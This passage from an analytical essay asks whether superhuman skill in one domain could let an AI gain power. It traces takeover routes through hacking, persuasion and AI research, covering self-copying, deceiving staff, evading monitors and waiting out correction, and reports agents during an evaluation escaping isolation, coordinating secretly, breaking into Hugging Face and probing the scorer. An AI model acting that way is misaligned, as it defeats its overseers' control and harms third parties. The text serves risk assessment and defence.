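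Hackenburg and colleagues point out other limits. Experienced politicians, negotiators or salespeople might do better than the people they tested. All the persuaders were strangers, so a friend or a family doctor might have an advantage that no amount of information would overcome. Few people outside a paid study would give a stranger 14 minutes of attention. Even so, their study is probably the most direct comparison of AI with top human performers in any of the power-granting domains.

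### From opinions to actions

In the fourth experiment, participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate to the charity. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more on average, and those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more, roughly three times the increase.

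Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 people from the opinion experiments gave new ratings, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. It is unclear whether repeated conversations, such as daily use of an AI model, would sustain the effects.

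Participants in these experiments had little to lose. Someone who changes an opinion in a survey gives up nothing, and the donors gave up at most £1 that they had just received. A system trying to gain power might need an engineer to hand over a password, or an official to approve a payment against the rules. That person would risk losing their job or going to prison, could take time to think, and might report the request. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test requests like these, although they warn that a misaligned AI could try to influence the people whose job is to check it.

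Results on opinions are therefore weak evidence about whether AI can persuade someone to betray a duty, which would bring a system much closer to seizing power. AI may still have this ability. A system inside a company could work on the same few employees for months, and might need only one of them to give in. For now, an assessor can say that AI is better than very good human persuaders at changing opinions in text and raising small donations, but its effect on people with something serious to lose is unknown.

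### Forecasting

Researchers usually cannot wait to see whether a strategy works, so they often test one skill it depends on, predicting events. Someone who can predict which candidate will win or which product will sell has an advantage in deciding what to do. Forecasts are easy to score once the event has happened, and no model can have memorised the answer in advance.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which AI bots answer the same questions as professional forecasters. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) said that AI was not yet better than the professionals and projected that it might overtake them by mid-2027. From January to April 2026, a team of ten professionals competed against a team of the best bots on 99 questions. Metaculus combined each team's forecasts and scored the combined forecasts against each other, with zero meaning equal accuracy and a negative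 score meaning that the professionals did better. The result was very close, with the bots scoring −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37). In the previous such contest, in the second quarter of 2025, they scored −20.03.

The humans won by a narrow margin that could easily be due to luck. They were more accurate on 64% of the questions, but the bots' wins tended to be larger. The human advantage was clearer in individual scores, since nine of the ten professionals scored higher than every bot.

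Evidence from later in the year is more favourable to AI. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction. For the first time, one system also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, which often require judgement about unusual events. The comparison's main weakness is that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on newer questions.

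On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. His bot beat four start-ups that had together raised more than $15 million. If one person can build such a system with so little time and money, good forecasts will not stay scarce for long.

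The cup is a less strict test than it sounds. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that its hundreds of entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters and that a season has only about fifty questions. Rankings also depend on how many questions people answer. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one bot came 33rd out of 1,130 in the spring cup, but it was also 33rd among the 54 forecasters who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which is much less impressive. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the start-ups compares such placings to exhibition results, though he changed his mind during the year and now thinks that AI is close to human performance.

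Strategy, unlike ordinary forecasting, requires knowing what would happen under one course of action rather than another, so a system could be excellent at predicting whether a government will fall and still be poor at deciding how to bring one down. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them. That test was about a year old when the post appeared. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement but thought that AI was still behind the top superforecasters.

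### Planning over long periods

Even perfect skill at planning might bring a limited advantage. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, accept that AI will surpass people in many fields, including hacking and software engineering. They argue that extra intelligence helps much less with long-range strategy, for this reason:

1. The further ahead anyone tries to predict, the more uncertain the outcome becomes.
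2. In a chaotic world, where small differences grow into large ones, even the best forecaster eventually does no better than a simple rule of thumb.
3. Beyond that point, more intelligence brings almost no benefit.
4. Strategies for companies and countries often depend on events that far away.

In weather forecasting, for example, a powerful computer is very useful for predicting tomorrow's rain, but it can do little better than the seasonal average when predicting the weather on a particular day three months from now.

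Barak and Edelman also cite the scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance examination. Doctors averaged 7.4, while the heads of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7 and members of parliament 6.4, but the company heads earned about three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that leaders do not come from the top 0.1% of scorers, as they would if quick reasoning were the key to leadership.

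Long plans may also be hard for AI to learn. Suppose a system receives a reward only at the end of a plan with 50 steps, and each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end. The chance of reaching the reward is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so the system would learn very little from nearly every attempt. A chess program can also return to an earlier position and try another move, which is impossible for a company that has spent ten years on a failed plan.

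Barak and Edelman conclude that the relevant contest is between an AI with long-term goals and people who use specialised AI for shorter tasks. They imagine one firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and another staffed entirely by AI. They expect better strategy to give the second firm little or no advantage. If they are right, superhuman skill at strategy would give only slightly more advantage than expert skill, and the domain would do badly on the second question in the test for inclusion.

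#### Replies

A commenter on the essay objects that an AI needs to find only one long-range strategy with a large advantage, whereas Barak and Edelman have to argue that none exists. This is a fair point against the confident title, though Barak and Edelman claim only that their conclusions are likely. Another commenter doubts the division between jobs, pointing out that some scientific programmes take decades while many company heads think mainly about the next quarter.

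The Swedish figures have another possible explanation. Medical schools select people by examination, whereas companies and voters also care about ambition, charm and connections. The scores also cover only the human range, so they cannot show what a system far outside it would achieve.

A more serious problem is that someone can pursue a distant goal through short-term decisions. A ship's captain cannot predict the weather three weeks ahead, but will still reach port sooner with a better forecast every morning. Similarly, an AI that revised its plans each day would not need to foresee every step toward gaining power. Chaos makes a detailed long-term plan useless, but it protects people much less from an opponent that reacts faster and makes slightly better choices each time.

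Skill can also extend the period over which prediction works. The Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which human superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. Capable AI forecasters have not existed for long enough to be tested over longer periods. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI start-up Mantic, thinks human judgement is still better over those periods.

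The argument therefore succeeds against the idea of a machine that plans every move for the next twenty years. It is much less reassuring about contests that last days or months, where the evidence for AI forecasting is also strongest.

### Business, negotiation and war

Profit is an obvious measure of success in business, but it depends on what competitors do. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with Ajeya Cotra, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that it makes sense to speak of an AI's ability to run a successful company. He argues that success requires an edge over rivals, and an AI that everyone can use gives nobody an edge. Cotra agrees that the bar for success would keep rising, but she thinks human executives might remain in charge only in name, because any company that overruled its AI would lose to companies that did not. Narayanan thinks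 the world is heading that way too, but gradually, and he is not sure that it is a safety risk.

An assessor should test a system's business skill against that of people using current tools. Even if the system only matched them, it might gain influence because they could become dependent on it.

Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, are one real business in which AI already competes. According to the Hindustan Times, a developer at the forecasting start-up Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the site Kalshi. At that rate, another seven months would turn this into more than $100 billion, which is surely more than anyone could win there. The return was also the sixth-best in the site's history, and the press does not report on the many people who lost their $35. Another start-up, FutureSearch, has gained 6% since June on a portfolio of $100,000, which is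 probably a better guide to ordinary results.

In both cases people owned the accounts and kept the money, so the AI provided uplift to its users rather than enriching itself. Customers now pay for such forecasts. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that hedge funds have been the quickest to buy them and that Mantic has worked for the British government. AI might therefore gain influence over strategy as an adviser long before anyone lets it make the decisions.

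The best-known test of negotiation dates from 2022, when Meta announced Cicero, an AI system that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make private agreements and then move their armies at the same time. Cicero had to predict the other players' moves and persuade them to help it. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of people who had played more than one game. This was a strong result, but it did not show that Cicero was better than the best humans. Diplomacy also has fixed rules, a small board and low stakes, whereas a real negotiator may face the same people for years and cannot easily recover from a reputation for breaking promises.

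Another problem with war games is that their designers must decide what happens when armies meet. A system can win by exploiting a mistaken assumption that only a real war would reveal. Computer games at least let researchers reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation, to study conditional forecasts in this way. The method measures cause and effect well, but skill in the game may not carry over to a real crisis.

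Narayanan admires the Cyber Grand Challenge, a hacking contest that ended in 2016, because it set AI systems against one another and made them defend themselves within seconds. A similar contest for business or military planning, in which human teams could use AI, would be more informative than a single score against a passive simulation.

### A prediction put to the test

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI is a technology like electricity or the internet, rather than something akin to a separate species. They predicted that AI would not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, and they made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. A comment on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, quotes their qualification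 to the forecasting prediction: "particularly teams of humans and especially if augmented with simple automated tools".

The new results on forecasting come close to refuting the first part of the prediction. Trained individuals no longer have a clear lead, and an AI has won a cup that humans used to win. But most of the evidence shows AI matching people rather than outperforming them by a meaningful margin. The tests also mix geopolitics with subjects such as company results and oil prices. For teams, the focus of the qualification, the best evidence is the spring contest, which the professionals narrowly won. The prediction has therefore held so far, but the bots closed almost the whole gap in about a year. It will now fail unless the unpredictability of politics keeps AI at about the human level.

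Anyone who wants to settle the prediction should agree beforehand on which tools the human team may use. Professional forecasters already use AI for research. If a human team could also look up the best AI forecaster's answers, it could copy them, and no AI would ever beat it by much. "Simple automated tools" presumably excludes this kind of access.

Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments show AI outperforming trained humans at persuasion, but they do not really test the second part, persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Someone who gives 21 pence to a children's charity may be glad to have done so. The researchers also cite work in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs or to buy things. A false belief or a bad purchase may harm a person, but neither shows that the person knowingly acted against their interests, or that a trained human would have been less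 persuasive.

Narayanan still defended the wider view in July 2026, in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?*. He called it correct and useful unless some future break occurs, for instance through recursive self-improvement. His prediction about persuasion could be tested sooner. Researchers could give participants money, tell them they would lose it if they revealed a code, and have AI models and experienced human negotiators try to get the code. The stakes would be far lower than those facing an official with a career to protect, but participants would at least have a clear reason to refuse.

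## Deciding whether one domain is enough

On a literal reading of Carlsmith's definition, a system that outperformed the best humans at hacking and nothing else would meet the capability condition. Whether it would be dangerous depends on the kind of danger an assessor has in mind. People who disagree about this are often defending different claims:

1. A system with one superhuman skill could do great damage.
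2. It could gain substantial power.
3. It could permanently disempower humanity.

Suppose the superhuman hacker wipes the records of a large bank. It has done great damage but has no more money or influence than before. If it instead steals money from the bank and spends it on computers, it has gained power, although investigators may find the computers and switch them off. To disempower humanity permanently, it would have to reach a position from which no government, company or rival AI system could remove it.

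Each claim needs its own evidence. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that support for one step of a path to catastrophe does not automatically support the rest. They also distinguish permanent disempowerment from extinction and from an irreversible collapse of civilisation. People could gradually lose control by handing more and more decisions to AI systems, yet remain alive and prosperous. A disaster could also kill millions and leave the survivors in control.

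An assessor should look at both the steps in each route to lasting control and the number of routes. If a route has five steps, and each has an even chance of success once the previous one has succeeded, the chance of completing the route is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If there are ten such routes and they are independent, the chance that at least one works is about 27%. Real routes share obstacles, such as the need for computing power, so they would tend to fail together and the true figure would be lower.

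### How one skill could lead to others

Bostrom singles out skill at improving AI among the superpowers he lists, because a system could use it to acquire the rest. A system that was superhuman at AI research and mediocre at everything else could redesign itself or train a successor. The new version would be better at AI research, so it could make further improvements. Eventually it could acquire the skills it lacked, such as hacking or persuasion.

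If this is right, one skill is enough to start with, but the system that finally takes power has many. The argument also assumes that a good AI researcher can teach an AI any skill. Programming gives quick feedback, but a system learning to win over government ministers would have few chances to practise. Carlsmith notes that gaining a capability may require data, computing power and slow trial and error in the real world. If developers needed enormous resources to train the first system, that system might need even more to train a better one. The successor might also have different objectives, which would make it a rival to the first system.

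A system could also use one skill to make up for lacking another. Readers discussing Bostrom's chapter online suggested that a superb manipulator could get human researchers to improve it, and that a system with plenty of money might need only ordinary social skills to do the same. It could get the money through hacking or business, and if it cannot write a persuasive letter, it can hire someone who can.

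Hiring people works well for an AI system with only one skill when the other skills it needs are openly sold. It works less well for help with something illegal, because each person the system hires may report it. The system would also find it hard to judge the help it buys, just as someone who knows nothing about chip design finds it hard to tell a good chip designer from a confident bad one.

Carlsmith thinks that specialisation would help keep AI safe. A system that was good at one kind of scientific research, but not at hacking, persuasion, investing or military strategy, seems to him much less dangerous than a general one and about as useful for curing cancer. But he warns that specialised systems could still be very dangerous. A system skilled at hacking could copy itself widely, one skilled at science could design a new virus, one skilled at manipulation could swing an election, and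 one in control of automated weapons could use them.

These examples support different claims. Releasing a virus would do great damage, while swinging an election would change who holds power, though perhaps only until the next one. A system that copied itself widely would be hard to remove, but it would not yet control anything else. Carlsmith doesn't present any of them as a complete route to permanent disempowerment. He adds in a note that a system is most dangerous when it seeks power through the skill it excels at. A great hacker who writes badly, for example, would not be much of a threat if he sought power through journalism.

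### Three chains from skill to power

People most often suggest that AI research, hacking or persuasion could be enough on its own. For each skill, an assessor can trace the steps from the skill to the resource it brings and on to what the system does next, until the system needs something that the original skill does not supply.

#### AI research

Skill at AI research yields better models, and it can also make it possible to run more copies of them. If better methods halved the computing power needed for each copy, and this happened four times in a year, the same computers could run 16 times as many copies by the end of the year. The next step would be to use these models to gain power outside the laboratory, such as by selling services or finding flaws in other companies' software.

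At this stage the system needs more than skill at research. The company owns the computers, chooses which models to train and can inspect the results, so a system with no other skill would depend on staff to keep approving its work. Staff may be happy to do so because the work is valuable. Over time, the system's successors could gain real influence without breaking any rules, by writing most of the company's code and advising its managers.

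To act against the staff's wishes, the system would have to hide what it was doing to the models, which takes deception, or move a copy elsewhere, which takes hacking. It might acquire both skills through its own research. An assessor should therefore test both the system and its successors, and measure how quickly the successors improve. The system would also still rely on people for chips and electricity, which software improvements do not produce.

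#### Hacking

Hacking is the most direct way to get resources that belong to someone else. Carlsmith writes that a developer may notice and shut down a system that tries to open a Bitcoin wallet, but that people may struggle to get rid of one that has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. In an extreme case, he suggests, they might have to shut down the internet or destroy existing computers to remove every copy.

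Hacking skill alone may not be enough for an AI system to run copies of itself or spend stolen money. Leading AI models need many specialised chips, so most hacked computers could store part of a model but not run it at a useful speed. Data centres have enough chips, but their owners may notice unauthorised use. To spend stolen money, the system must get it through a bank or exchange before anyone freezes it, which may require false documents or a human accomplice.

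An AI with superhuman hacking ability could also take over a power grid and threaten to switch it off. Governments might make concessions, at least for a while. But the AI would have to negotiate, and it would need electricity for its own computers. It would also depend on technicians to replace failed parts, unless it controlled robots that could do the job. It could therefore do great damage and gain substantial power, but it couldn't keep that power for long without people or machines.

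#### Persuasion

A persuasive system has less trouble with physical work because it can get people to do it. *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020), also published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, considers what might happen if AI became very good at persuasion before it became generally intelligent. The essay describes tools that choose what people read, chatbots that argue for a given conclusion, and a "coach" that advises its user during a conversation.

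Kokotajlo thinks such tools would be a big deal even if they were not irresistible, for example if a coach made requests 30% more likely to succeed or a tool made an idea spread at a 10% higher rate. Small advantages can accumulate. If two ideas start with equal audiences and one grows 10% more in each round of sharing, its audience will be about 6.7 times the other's after 20 rounds (1.1²⁰). In practice the idea would run out of new people to reach, and its opponents would probably adopt the same tools.

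Kokotajlo expects ideological movements to use persuasion tools on their own members as well as on outsiders. Large movements would have more money and data to improve their tools, so the world might end up with fewer, stronger ideologies that are harder to leave. He doubts that the truth would win if every side had powerful tools for argument.

In this account, the people who use the tools gain the power, and the tools may have no aims of their own. The essay's original title included the phrase "AI takeover without AGI or agency" as a question, and Kokotajlo later called the phrase a mistake. He also labelled the essay speculation, expected progress to be gradual, and thought defences would improve too. His argument gives good reason to think one skill could change which people hold power and make other dangers harder for society to deal with. It is weaker evidence that a persuasive AI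 system would take power for itself.

*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, a later forum post, describes a system that has its own aims and can shape beliefs on a large scale, but cannot yet seize infrastructure without too much risk of detection and shutdown. Its best strategy is to build human support first and act more directly later. Persuasion weakens the opposition, but the system still needs another way to take control at the end.

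Another post, *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, suggests that a system might need to persuade only the leader of an AI company. This would take far fewer steps, because a chief executive can grant computing power and permissions that a hacker would have to steal. But Hackenburg and colleagues' results on opinions do not show that AI could get a particular person to make a particular decision. A chief executive who began making strange decisions would also have to explain them to a board, employees and perhaps regulators.

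The people in the chain are its main weakness. They may change their minds, quarrel with one another or tell a journalist. If the effects of persuasion fade, the system has to keep persuading them. They must also have the skills that the system lacks, so to set up its own chip factory, the system would have to recruit thousands of specialists and keep them working together for years.

Each of these chains could plausibly lead to substantial power, which is enough for Carlsmith's capability condition, though none leads to permanent disempowerment through the original skill alone. A single skill can therefore justify treating a system as over the threshold, even though it doesn't show that the system could complete a takeover.

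### Why skill might not bring lasting power

#### Opponents with strong AI

Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that supercapabilities do not entail superpowers, because the result of a conflict also depends on what the other side can do. A system that plans attacks better than any human general may face a defence that other AI systems have planned equally well. Drexler expected developers to create many specialised AI services, which people could combine and use for protection. People could get most of the benefits of advanced AI this way without building a single agent that pursued its own broad goals.

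One reply is that equally skilled sides may still be unevenly matched. If people review each step of the defence, it will react more slowly than an agent that acts alone. A military that fears losing for this reason may hand more and more decisions to AI. The defenders' systems might also share the attacker's faults, particularly if the same developer trained both.

Drexler has since acknowledged that language models may make general agents easier to build than he had thought, and that dangerous agents could emerge. His distinction still holds, because a skill that overwhelms today's defenders may achieve little against defenders with similar AI. The distinction is least reassuring in the first weeks or months after a new capability appears, when one developer may have it before most defenders do.

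#### Secrecy, computing power and infrastructure

Carlsmith expects governments, banks, data centres, factories and other institutions to watch for AI systems that seek power. A system might hide behind a shell company or impersonate a human, but some activities are hard to conceal, such as research and manufacturing that require large buildings, deliveries and staff. Easing one constraint also tightens others. More computing power would let a system run more copies of itself, but it would use more electricity and leave more records for an investigator to find.

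However, a system might not need to hide. Carlsmith thinks that misaligned systems could at some point operate openly, perhaps with human support or tolerance. A system might also behave well for years after its release and seek power only once it was less likely to be corrected, for instance because other AI systems had already disrupted society. People might then decide that taking back what the system had gained wasn't worth it, and settle for sharing power with it.

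Waiting is also risky for the system, because its owners could replace it with a newer model or discover its objectives by studying it. A system that gained influence openly would have to remain useful, which would give people chances to notice how dependent on it they were becoming. Carlsmith's constraints are therefore a strong argument against a quick takeover by a system with one skill, but a weaker one against a slow increase in its influence.

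#### Surviving without people

RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, examined a more extreme outcome in its 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The researchers considered whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. They concluded that this would be very difficult, although they could not rule it out. According to the report, an AI system would need:

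- the objective of causing extinction;
- integration with key cyber-physical systems, meaning computers that control physical equipment;
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people so that they help it and do not detect it.

Of RAND's requirements, only persuasion and deception are skills of the kind that Carlsmith's threshold covers. An objective is a motive, while integration and survival depend largely on what equipment exists and who has connected it to AI. An AI that was brilliant at hacking might get into a chemical plant's control systems, but hacking would not give it a self-repairing data centre if nobody had built one. RAND's requirements are therefore a good reason to doubt that any single skill would be enough to cause extinction.

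Someone worried about disempowerment can reply that RAND set a higher bar than necessary. A system aiming to rule, rather than kill everyone, could keep people alive to maintain its computers, and it would not need robots as long as enough people worked for it. But it would then depend on those people, who could strike or sabotage the machines. Whether it could hold power permanently would depend on how well it could monitor them or how quickly it could replace them.

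#### Autonomy and generality

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, argued in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system with only one or two of these properties is easier to control. A program that predicts protein structures, for instance, may be extremely good at that task, but it does not act on its own and can do little else. Aguirre proposes rules that become stricter as a system combines more of the properties.

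On this view, a superhuman hacker that could do nothing else would need careful oversight but would not be in the most dangerous group. Generality seems to matter because, in the chains above, a system that reaches the limit of its original skill has to do something different, such as open an account, recruit a technician or plan a delivery. A general system could at least attempt all of these without buying the missing skill.

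The first reply is that great damage requires much less than general intelligence. The NotPetya software had none, yet it spread from computer to computer on its own. Another reply is Carlsmith's warning that specialised systems, if coordinated well enough, could act much like a single general agent. He also thinks developers may find it most efficient to train a general model and then adapt it to particular tasks.

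Developers have largely taken that approach. GPT-6 Astra, for example, can write software, solve mathematical problems and hold a conversation, so it is not a dedicated hacking program. Leading models that are superhuman at one skill and helpless at everything else may therefore be rare. Aguirre seems right about which systems are most likely to gain lasting power, but that is no reason to worry less about the damage a narrower system could do.

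#### Limits on power

Narayanan and Kapoor also divide intelligence into "capability and power" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025), and they use this distinction to argue that people can remain in control of very advanced AI. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they would rather prevent capability from turning into power than try to limit capability itself. An operator could, for example, give a system only the permissions its task requires, monitor what it does and keep a reliable way to stop it.

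*Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on the essay, traces the disagreement to whether greater capability means greater power. People who fear superintelligence tend to treat more capable models as more powerful, while Narayanan and Kapoor do not assume this and look to institutions, incentives and regulation for safety. Their companion guide, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, describes a long causal chain between improvements in capability and effects on society, in which AI's benefits and risks appear when it is deployed.

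A clear advantage of this approach is that it accounts for where people deploy a system. A system with superb hacking skills is very useful if it can only read a copy of a company's code and report flaws to one engineer. The same system would be much more worrying if it were connected to the internet and a bank account. An assessor who tested only its skill would give it the same score in both cases.

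A critical post, *ai is not normal technology*, accepts some of the points about slow adoption and the difference between benchmarks and real use, but objects that the essay understates how transformative AI could be. A more specific problem is that hacking and persuasion are largely skills at obtaining access that nobody meant to give. Carlsmith illustrates this with Bob, a contractor whose employer pays him but keeps him out of the company's bank account. This works because Bob probably cannot break in. If he became a good enough hacker, he could gain access without his employer knowing.

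Limits on a system's power therefore depend partly on limiting its capability, or at least on knowing how capable it is, because security controls have to be stronger than its ability to get around them. Physical separation is more robust, since a system cannot hack its way out through a network connection it doesn't have. But most of the money in AI comes from systems that can use the internet, handle files and deal with customers, so operators have strong reasons to connect them.

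### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets for other developers, while OpenAI was evaluating the agents' hacking ability. In an independent investigation published in August, METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

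The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible and moved to contain them. In August OpenAI said it had also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks.

The incident gives some support to the view that one skill can be enough. The agents hacked their way out of a test and into another company's systems, and OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to discover who had probably carried it out. A system trying to copy itself elsewhere might have made good use of that time. The agents also defeated a limit on their power, since OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. They did so during an evaluation, so the danger can begin before a company releases a model to the public.

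However, the agents also needed some skill at communication and organisation to share what they had learned and work together. Even with access to Hugging Face, they still ran on computers that people controlled, and OpenAI could act against them once it had identified them. The break-in shows how hacking can be a first step towards power, but it left the agents well short of lasting independence.

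METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. They were not evidently trying to gain money, political influence or a permanent place to run outside OpenAI. Their failure to keep power is therefore weak evidence of what a group with the same skills could achieve if it tried to keep it. The incident also can't be treated as a failed takeover, because the agents do not seem to have attempted one.

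The size of the group matters too, and an assessor could count all 700 agents as one system under Carlsmith's definition. OpenAI's intention to isolate the agents did not justify assessing them separately, because they found a way to communicate.

### How improving defences move the threshold

If defenders repair the weaknesses that made an attack possible, the same agents may fail the next time. Their skill has not changed, but it now brings less power. Sienicki and Sienicki express the relationship as a gap:

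G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI(t) is the consequential capability of AI systems at time t, and C_control(t) is the combined ability of people, institutions and technical safeguards to monitor, restrict and interrupt them. The gap between the two widens if AI capability grows faster than control. Nobody has a common unit for the two quantities, so the formula cannot give a numerical threshold. The gap can also widen while existing safeguards remain adequate, or stay the same when they were never adequate.

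Software flaws make the idea more concrete, since one can count discoveries and repairs. Suppose an AI system finds 100 serious flaws a month and defenders repair 80. After a year, the system can still exploit 240 flaws. If the defenders then start using AI and repair 120 a month, while the system continues to find 100, they will clear the backlog in another year. Hacking would bring the AI system much less power at the end of the second year than at the end of the first, even though the system was just as skilled.

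The total can be misleading, because an attacker may need only one flaw in the right place. Defenders also have to install each repair, and a hospital or power station may be unable to switch off its equipment whenever a new one appears. An assessor should therefore look at the defences of the systems that would give an attacker the most power, rather than those of the average company.

As a defence against persuasion, Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes tools that would add context to misleading material anywhere on the internet and highlight sentences that are persuasive but misleading. These might limit an AI system's influence over public opinion, but they would do less to protect an employee who had been talking privately to the same system for months.

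An organisation could require two people to approve important decisions. If an AI system could persuade 5% of employees to break a rule, and it had one attempt at a pair chosen at random, its chance of persuading both would be about 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05). The protection would be much weaker if the system could choose the pair, or if one employee helped to persuade the other. Even so, a two-person rule could raise the level of persuasive skill that a system needed to gain power, without any change to the system itself.

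Skill at AI research can strain every defence at once, because it can make a system better at hacking and persuasion while people are still responding to the previous version. Carlsmith notes that rapid progress gives society less time to learn from failures and correct them. Defenders may also be at a disadvantage if they use only AI systems they have good reason to trust, since safer systems may cost more or perform worse.

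A developer could reduce this problem by giving defenders access to a new model before releasing it more widely, so that they have time to find and repair the weaknesses it could exploit. Early access would not help much if the model was already seeking power inside the developer's own network, so the developer would need to strengthen its defences before training or testing the model.

An assessor should count only defences that are already in place. If a company announces that it will replace vulnerable control software in its power stations within two years, the assessor should judge the AI system against the old software until the company has replaced it.

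## Judging a system that is strong in some domains and weak in others

An assessor who tests a system in every domain will usually find it stronger in some than in others. It may exploit software flaws better than almost anyone and still be a mediocre negotiator. Researchers call a system jagged when its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from that of humans.

The term goes back to Dell'Acqua and colleagues' 2023 field experiment with management consultants. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) summarises the finding that AI substantially improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. How hard a task seemed to a person was a poor guide to whether AI could do it.

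Toner's October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, gives examples of uneven ability. Models that answered about half of a set of PhD-level questions had trouble determining whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. When Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop for employees, Claude chose the stock and set the prices. But it did little to pursue an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, and it sold metal objects at a loss because it had not looked up what they cost.

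Newer models may no longer make these mistakes, but assessors still face a difficulty because Carlsmith's definition counts only a system's strengths, and the system's weaknesses may also affect whether a plan to gain power would succeed.

### Measuring unevenness

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to put a number on jaggedness. The paper comes from Google DeepMind, and the method works as follows:

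1. Choose a set of tasks, and find the average human score and the standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's scores vary) for each.
2. Subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation. The result shows how many standard deviations the model is above or below people.
3. Cap each result, for instance at 3 and −3, so that one extreme score does not swamp the others.
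4. Calculate the standard deviation of the capped results. This is the jaggedness index.

The worked example has two tasks. On AIME 2025, a mathematics contest with a maximum score of 15, the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation was 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, which is (13.2 − 6.24) ÷ 3.5, or 1.99 standard deviations above the average. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, the model scored 41%. People averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, so the model was 1.02 standard deviations below average. With only two tasks, the index is half the difference between 1.99 and −1.02, or about 1.50.

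| Model | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Gemini 3 Pro was better at both tasks, but its index was lower because its weaker skill had improved more. The index measures only how far apart a model's skills are, so a lower index doesn't show that the newer model is safer. A system three standard deviations above people at everything would have an index of zero, as would one three standard deviations below them.

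The cap also makes Carlsmith's threshold harder to apply. If scores follow a normal distribution, about one person in 740 is more than three standard deviations above the average. In a profession of 74,000 people, that would be about 100, and a system could reach the cap without matching the best of them. The tests in the example have even lower ceilings. A perfect score would be 2.50 standard deviations above the average in mathematics and 1.57 in visual reasoning, so neither test could show that a model was far beyond the best humans.

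Morris and colleagues recommend the full profile alongside the index, and an assessor concerned with power needs the profile more than the index. The profile should cover the power-granting domains, compare the system with leading experts rather than average adults, and include results above any cap.

A single overall score can hide differences that matter for safety. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) scores AI systems on a combination of misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and ability to evade monitoring. The overall scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17, which is too low to enable loss of control, according to the paper. Two models, Qwen3-14B and MiniMax-M2.5, had similar overall scores for markedly different reasons. A developer would respond differently to a skilled system with harmless motives than to an unskilled one with harmful motives,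 even if their overall scores were identical.

### How skills combine

Whether an uneven system crosses the threshold depends on how the assessor combines its scores across domains. Suppose a system is four times as good as the best human at hacking and AI research, but half as good at persuasion and strategy. Its scores are 4, 4, 0.5 and 0.5, and the assessor sets the threshold at 1.

| Rule | Calculation | Result | Over the line? |
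|---|---|---|---|
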